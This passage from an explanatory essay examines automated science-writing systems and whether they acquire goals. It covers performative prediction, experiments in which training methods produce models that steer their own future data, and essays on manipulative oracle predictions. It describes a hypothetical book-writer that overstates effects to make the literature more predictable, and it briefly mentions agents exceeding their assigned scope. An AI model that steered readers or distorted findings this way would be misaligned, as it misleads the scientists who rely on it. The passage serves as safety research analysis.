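The last figure matters most for a book, because a synthesis has to combine results rather than just summarize them one by one. It is also the least certain, since it rests on only 19 statements and a standard 95% interval runs from about 36% to 77%. Still, the interpretations were noticeably less accurate than the other 83 statements, of which 70 were accurate, and chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. Mitchener and colleagues think the likely cause is that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Their evaluators also noticed that its claims tended to be too strong.

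Kosmos's 82.1% for literature and WikiCrow's 83.0% are not directly comparable, because WikiCrow's graders read the papers it cited, while Kosmos's evaluators had to find support for themselves. Neither figure is high enough for a book written without supervision. At Kosmos's overall rate, a chapter with 300 statements would contain about 60 wrong ones, and Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important. They designed Kosmos for scientists who will check what it produces.

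### The AI Scientist: choosing the question as well

The three systems described so far write about a topic that somebody else picked. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university researchers, also decides what to investigate. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, reports that the system needs only a broad area of machine learning to start from. The system proposes ideas, discards those too similar to existing papers, writes and runs the code for its experiments, and writes a paper about the results.

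The more independent of its two versions passes through four stages, from a first working prototype to experiments that test which parts of a method matter. Within a stage, it tries several experiments in parallel, fixes those that crash and builds on those that look best. The first stage ends when a basic prototype runs, and the second when the results settle down and the code works on at least two datasets. The last two continue until they use up their computing budget. A whole paper takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

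With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of these papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper's average score of 6.33 was above the workshop's acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The team withdrew all three, as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference. People had chosen which papers to send by checking their code, formatting and fit with the workshop's theme, but had not changed the text.

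Lu and colleagues give no accuracy rate for individual statements, but they list inaccurate citations among common failures. Reviewers can accept a paper that cites its sources wrongly, so acceptance is a poor substitute for the experts' checks of WikiCrow.

The AI Scientist comes closer than the others to aiming at an outcome. In its simpler version, the model is told to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish a paper". Publication depends on what reviewers decide, so it is an outcome in the sense used here. It is unclear whether the instruction makes the system pursue publication or only affects the style of the ideas it proposes. The successful paper doesn't settle this. It reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about methods that had failed, but the team had told the system about the theme, so it may have followed the theme without estimating what reviewers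 would like.

Lu and colleagues built an automated reviewer to predict whether a conference would accept a paper. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy was 66%, about the same as that of human reviewers in an earlier study; guessing gives roughly 50%. They used it to compare models and computing budgets, but a developer could instead have the paper-writing system produce twenty drafts and submit the one with the highest predicted chance of acceptance. The combined system would then clearly be choosing its text for an expected outcome, without any change to the language model.

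### The four systems compared

| | Beta Writer | WikiCrow | Kosmos | The AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the topic** | The publisher and its experts | The developers, from a list of genes | A scientist, who also supplies the data | People name a field and the system picks the question |
| **What picks the next step** | A fixed sequence | A script between sections, a language model within them | The system, after each cycle | The system, within a set order of stages |
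| **What the models learned from** | Unspecified text for the neural network; experts' preferences set the balance of methods | General training of commercial models | General training of language models; training Kosmos itself is future work | General training of commercial models |
| **What ends a run** | The last summary | The last section; each search stops after enough evidence or a few tries | The system judges the objective met, within 12 hours | Working code for the early stages, then the budget |
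| **Measured accuracy** | No error rate reported | 83.0% of statements cited and supported | 79.4% of statements accurate | No rate for statements; one paper in three above the workshop's threshold |

Readers can't use the accuracy row to rank the designs, because the tasks, models and standards of checking differ. The figures are also probably out of date. Lu and colleagues found that their automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers produced by newer models, and better models may also improve WikiCrow and Kosmos.

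None of the developers reports training a system on citations, sales or anything else that happened after publication. In this respect, all four systems differ from the outcome-trained version. They also differ from the book-writing system, because each run produces a finished text and stops, and none of them goes back to an earlier edition when a journal retracts a paper.

People are also still involved in much of the writing that machines do from papers. The Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, has AI agents draft summaries of its researchers' papers, including *The AI Scientist* (2026), and its staff edit the summaries before publication.

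### Planning within the task

The evidence suggests that a fixed outline is enough for a reference book, provided the system has some freedom to decide what to read. WikiCrow worked this way, and its statements matched their sources more often than Wikipedia's did. A guide to common medicines could do the same, with one entry for each drug and the same headings in each.

None of these systems, with or without planning, has shown that it can accurately write a book that argues from one chapter to the next. The closest evidence is Kosmos's record on interpretation, which can support either side. Someone who agrees with Soares can say that systems do badly at synthesis because they don't yet pursue a result persistently enough. But Kosmos already pursues one for hours, through about 200 separate tasks, and its mistakes seem to come from poor judgement about what a finding means, which more persistence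 wouldn't obviously improve.

Where planning did help, the systems changed course because of the evidence they had. PaperQA2 searched again when it had too few relevant papers, and Kosmos abandoned an explanation that the data contradicted. A system that pursued an outcome would also have to change course for reasons outside the evidence. For example, if it learned that readers liked explanations built around a single gene, it would look for such an explanation. PaperQA2 receives a count of its papers, evidence and costs, and Kosmos receives its own earlier findings. Neither is set up to receive information about its readers, so neither could adjust to them during a run.

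That protection is only partial, as it was for Drexler's services, because the models may have picked up a preference for striking claims in training. Such a preference could explain the overconfidence in ContraCrow and the excessively strong claims in Kosmos, but simple errors of judgement would explain them equally well. None of the four evaluations tested which explanation was right.

Mitchener and colleagues expect that further training could bring Kosmos's "scientific taste" closer to that of experts, and so produce more valuable findings. Such training should improve the weakest part of the reports if the experts check the findings carefully, but it could teach the system to write for their approval if they reward whatever excites them. Armstrong had the same worry about tools that score an answer by how people react to it.

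An experimenter could test this directly by using MacDermott and colleagues' method to measure WikiCrow's goal-directedness toward citations, with pairs of sentences that its sources support equally well. At $4.48 an article, a hundred articles would cost less than $450, which is cheap by the standards of this research.

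## Does a system acquire a goal when its books change what it reads?

Each of those four systems stops after one text, so none has to read papers that its own writing has influenced, but the book-writing system would. If one edition reports that a drug works well, researchers may run more trials of it, and a year later the system will read results that its own text helped to produce. The worry is that it could start choosing what to write in order to influence the evidence it later reads, even if nobody rewarded it for anything except accuracy.

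### Two ways to be accurate

Researchers call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They distinguish two solutions for a model in this position. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that appear once people have acted on it, so retraining on those data would not change it. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error of any model when each is measured on the data it would bring about.

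Suppose the book states that a treatment has an effect size of t, where 0 means no effect. Later papers report an average of 0.2 + 0.5t, because researchers who expect a larger effect tend to find one. Their results scatter around that average with a variance of 0.10 − 0.1t, perhaps because a larger stated effect draws researchers towards one standard design. The expected squared error of the book's figure, measured against those papers, is

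error(t) = variance + (average − t)² = (0.10 − 0.1t) + (0.2 − 0.5t)².

| Effect stated in the book | Average in later papers | Variance of later papers | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.0900 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.0725 |
| **0.4 (stable)** | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.0600 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0525 |
| **0.6 (optimal)** | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.0500 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.0525 |

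If the first edition gives 0.2, the next papers average 0.3, and retraining moves the book's figure to 0.3. The papers after that average 0.35, and the figure keeps moving towards 0.4, covering half the remaining distance each time. At 0.4 the book's figure matches the papers' average, and the expected error is 0.06. The fixed-pipeline version could also reach 0.4 without retraining, by printing the average of the latest papers in every edition.

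A system that took its own influence into account would print 0.6. The papers would then average only 0.5, so the book would overstate the effect. But the papers' results would scatter less, and the expected error would fall to 0.05. The system would be misstating the effect because doing so makes the field more uniform and therefore easier to predict.

Developers could score both systems on accuracy with the same formula, but only the first system treats the papers as fixed. Each system could change its figure from 0.4 to 0.41. If the papers stay as they are, this raises the error from 0.0600 to 0.0601, so the first system leaves the figure alone. If the papers respond to the change, their average moves to 0.405 and their variance falls to 0.059, which lowers the error to about 0.0590. Only the second system is steering, because it makes the change on the basis of that response.

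The same thing happens in Perdomo and colleagues' example, where the chance that a coin lands heads depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of parameters, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%. Heads then comes up only 77% of the time, but the model's average loss is lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

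The stable answer can still be wrong. The book's 0.4 agrees with the papers partly because earlier editions raised the papers' average. If an edition had reported no effect, the papers that followed it would have averaged 0.2. So the first system could mislead a whole field without steering anyone.

Retraining may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges if the loss (the measure of error) is well behaved and the data don't change too much in response to the model. If the papers' average were 0.2 + 1.5t, where t is the number the book last printed, a book that started at 0.2 would then print 0.5, 0.95 and 1.625, and would keep climbing.

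A science book that overstates its findings can still be "optimal" for a firm that wants the lowest possible loss. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, observed that stable models can be far from optimal and developed algorithms that look for the optimum directly. An owner who used one on the book-writing system would be asking it to find 0.6. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that neither stability nor optimality implies the other in general, so an owner can't expect to get the stable answer by demanding the lowest error.

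### Changing how predictions are scored

Forecasters have long used *proper scoring rules*, which give an expert the highest expected score for reporting what they really believe. These rules assume that the report does not affect the result. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption and counts a forecast as honest if it matches what the expert believes will happen once the forecast is public. Under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never honest, unless it gives some result a probability of zero. In the paper's simple simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

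More than one forecast may also be honest. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. Under a standard scoring rule, the quadratic score, an honest forecast of 10% or 90% earns an expected 0.82 points and one of 60% earns 0.52. The rule rewards forecasts that leave less doubt, but it doesn't reward the bank's survival or its failure.

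Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that the possible inaccuracy shrinks as the forecast's influence shrinks, so the author of a book that nobody reads has little to gain by distorting it. For yes-or-no questions with limited influence, they can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as they like. This is impossible for questions with more than two possible results, such as the effect sizes a book might report. However, they found that repeated retraining leads to honest or nearly honest forecasts, as it did in the treatment example.

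Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proposed adding audits and penalizing experts who fail them. This could work for a publisher, but nobody will audit the book-writing system unless its owner arranges it before leaving. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead proposes zero-sum competition between predictors. If each predictor's reward is its own score minus its rival's, a more uniform field raises both scores and rewards neither predictor. An owner could leave this arrangement running, but it would require a second system.

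### Which training methods learn to steer

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests which training methods lead a system to use its ability to change its own input. It calls an incentive *hidden* if the system behaves as though the incentive weren't there. Changing the training method can *reveal* the incentive, even if the measure of success stays the same.

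In the first test, a model predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the best answer is zero for both. If the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. Steering the data this way makes the model less accurate now and more accurate later. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the model after each error to make that error smaller, almost never learned to steer.

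Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies of the model in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. Models in large populations often learned to influence what they would later have to predict. A model that happened to predict above 0.5 made its later predictions easier, so it scored well at the end of the interval and was copied.

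In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its present reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. The designers set the learning algorithm to maximize only the present reward, so the agent should always defect. Ordinary training produced agents that did, but population-based training again produced agents that gave up points now for points later.

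One method, Q-learning, steered without any outer loop. It estimates the value of each move from past rewards, and it failed in three of five runs, cooperating about 80–90% of the time. An agent that seldom changes its move mostly cooperates after cooperating, which pays 0, or defects after defecting, which pays −0.5. It therefore overestimates the value of cooperating, even if it ignores the future.

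Krueger and colleagues' remedy is *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner placed there gets the benefit.

| Training method | Task | Did it steer? | With context swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | Both tests | Almost never | Not needed |
| **Population-based training** | Both tests | Often, with large populations | Close to ordinary training, but up to 20% cooperation with ten learners and very short intervals |
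| **A reinforcement-learning outer loop** | Prisoner's dilemma | Yes, if it scored more than one step at a time | Steering much reduced |
| **Q-learning** | Prisoner's dilemma | In three of five runs | Steering much reduced |
| **Population-based training** | Simulated news recommender | Readers changed faster and further than with ordinary training | No useful effect |

The news recommender is the closest of these to a publisher. Seeing an article increased a simulated reader's interest in the topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Some change in the audience was therefore inevitable, and the experiment measured how much the outer loop, population-based training, added. Over 20 trials, it improved the recommender's accuracy faster but also made the readers' interests drift further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate,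 so tests of weaker ones would have missed it. By the end, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader.

These were tiny models in invented worlds, but the outer loop is easy to reproduce by accident. The book's owner might leave a script running that tries a different version of the predictor each year, scores it on the following year's papers, and keeps the version with the lowest error. One year's version prints 0.4 and has an error of 0.06. Another overstates effects slightly, prints 0.6 and has an error of 0.05, so the script keeps it. Bengio and colleagues rule out this kind of selection in training their disinterested predictor.

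The surviving version doesn't have to be goal-directed. It may just have a habit of rounding up, which the script preserved because of its effect on the literature. The writer whose habits happened to sell is a similar case.

Context swapping would be hard to arrange for the book. The owner could move each predictor to a new subject every year, so one that made cardiology more uniform would work on dermatology the next year. But the method assumes that the environments don't influence one another, and medical specialties borrow each other's methods and drugs.

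A later paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), instead tested a penalty for changing what users want. It compared simulated recommenders trained with and without the penalty. In one comparison, the recommender without the penalty scored 7.49 when judged by its users' final preferences, but −0.08 by their initial preferences. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21. The penalty somewhat reduced the system's apparent success but made it serve users' original preferences much better. To use such a penalty, the book's owner would need to estimate what scientists would have published if they had never read the book, which is much harder than finding a simulated user's initial preferences.

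### An oracle with no concept of itself

Another way to prevent steering is to keep the system from knowing that it affects anything. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019). His oracle would build a model of the world from data such as the contents of the internet, and nothing in that model would be singled out as "me". If the oracle ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it could learn from news stories that an AI project was using that computer, but it wouldn't conclude that it was that project.

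To find a cure for cancer, the system's users would ask for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years. They would then read the scenario and try the treatment themselves.

Byrnes considered what happens when an oracle's answers become part of its data. In his example, newspapers report that an oracle in Mexico has found the cure, and the reports are added to the oracle's data. Asked next about Alzheimer's disease, it may describe scientists in Mexico getting the answer from their oracle. It then has to predict that oracle's answer, as it would predict anything else. It would give a manipulative answer only if it predicted that the oracle in Mexico was manipulative, which Byrnes thought would be a bizarrely specific mistake. As a precaution, he suggested asking for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to an AI oracle. The book-writing system could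 similarly estimate what the literature would contain if its own book had never appeared.

A commenter agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe from problems of agency, but said nobody knew how to build one. A system that affects the world can often predict it better by taking its own effects into account, so training for accuracy may teach the system about itself. Byrnes accepted that some of his examples didn't show what he had claimed.

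Another participant thought that removing any feedback about the system from its data would be a more reliable protection, but doubted that anyone could do it. The participant had worked for a company that anonymised customer data to the legal standard and later found that it could still narrow any customer down to about three people. Scientific papers would be even harder to clean, because a researcher can follow the book's advice without citing it.

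The same participant pointed out that evolution has no concept of itself, yet produces organisms that preserve themselves and gather resources. The yearly script could likewise select a predictor that prints 0.6 even if neither the script nor the predictor represented itself. A system unaware of itself could not plan to influence its readers, but a selection process that rewards influence could still produce a system that influences them.

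Within weeks, Byrnes decided that self-unawareness was unnecessary. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, he relied instead on fixing the training data in advance and locking the model after training. Fixed data give the model no reward for making later data easier to predict, as in the training of Bengio and colleagues' predictor. This approach fits the book-writing system only if its model doesn't change after the owner leaves, which means the system can read new papers without training on them.

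Later the same month, in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, he became less sure. Imagine that users ask a predictor to name a promising material for solar cells, then train it on journal articles about whatever it names. Its candidates are pyrite and hematite, and it has learned that articles about pyrite are full of implausible nonsense, while those about hematite are clear. If it scores each answer together with the articles that would follow, it may name hematite because those articles are easier to predict. It would then be choosing its answer partly for the effect on what it reads next.

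A commenter replied that gradient descent wouldn't teach this. It moves a model's predictions towards what the model observes, so training should end at self-confirming predictions, without searching for those with the lowest overall error. In the treatment example, training should stop at 0.4 and not go on to 0.6. Byrnes agreed that the reasoning in favour of hematite was illogical, but thought a system that relied on rules of thumb might still reason that way. He asked whether anyone could test this on real language models. The commenter knew of no recent system that clearly behaved this way, though some showed related faults.

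By 2021, Byrnes thought the problem was probably less dangerous than he had feared. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* again recommends training a model on answers that already exist, such as the next word of an old document. It also shows how a system can drift without any error in its reasoning. Suppose people secretly watch a model's predictions about share prices. They buy when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. The model is often wrong about falls and seldom about rises, so it gradually stops predicting falls.

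One of his remedies is to give the model data on what people did with its predictions. The book-writing system would record which trials began after the researchers running them had read the book. It could then learn that some of the agreement it finds in the literature comes from its own earlier editions. But a system that can predict how readers respond can also work out how to influence them, so the record would be safe only if training didn't reward influencing them.

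### Agents left without a task

A system might acquire a goal through feedback from readers, or a capable system might acquire goals simply by running for a long time with nobody in charge. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) would count every autonomous system as goal-directed already, since a designer has to give it some task to start it. On that account, agents are the systems that can develop *additional* goals, as a capuchin monkey looking for food learns to crack things open with a stone. The question is then whether an unattended system develops any additional goals.

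*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) reports an experiment that ran six language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the model's closing notes from one cycle became its input for the next. The model could store memories and message an operator, but it couldn't act on anything else. The prompt said that the model had no external task and could do what it wanted.

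None of the models was idle or behaved at random. In seven runs, including all the GPT-5 and o3 runs, the model set itself a project. In one o3 run, the model began with the behaviour of ant colonies, moved on to a new search algorithm, and ended up looking for bugs in code it could not run. In four runs, the model designed experiments on itself, and in the other seven, including all three Claude Opus 4.1 runs, it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

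No model asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is mildly reassuring about instrumental goals, but ten cycles is a short time, and the models had little opportunity to gain anything. They also had more instructions than the title suggests. The prompt described an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that must choose what to explore. Szeider attributes the patterns to training on human text, and the consistency of some models across runs fits that explanation.

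*Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* (Ou, 2026) describes an informal trial by a single engineer. He gave an agent a clean computer and told it to decide for itself what to do, then restarted it after each piece of work, for 42 rounds per model. Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells that live and die by simple rules, and OpenAI's Codex built a to-do app. Ou says both made the same choice every time he started again from scratch, but he doesn't say how many times he did so. By the end, both had produced code too tangled to maintain.

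Ou had also left a team of four agents running for a week. A planner set the goals, and the other three wrote, tested and documented the software. Their changes became smaller until they were renaming variables and guarding against faults that would never occur. The planner never proposed rethinking the design. A book-writing system might decline in the same way, polishing old sentences instead of reading important papers.

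In both studies, the researcher had told the agent to find something to do. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) makes that step explicit, with a loop in which a language model sets its own next task. Neither a backup program nor the fixed-pipeline version has such a step, so these trials can't show that a system without one would develop goals. They do suggest that a system with one takes its projects from its training. A to-do app is also a modest goal, and neither agent seems to have cared whether anyone would use what it built.

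By contrast, the AI agents that acted outside their assigned scope in the 2026 incidents had been given tests to pass. The comparison is loose because Szeider's agents could reach almost nothing outside their scope.
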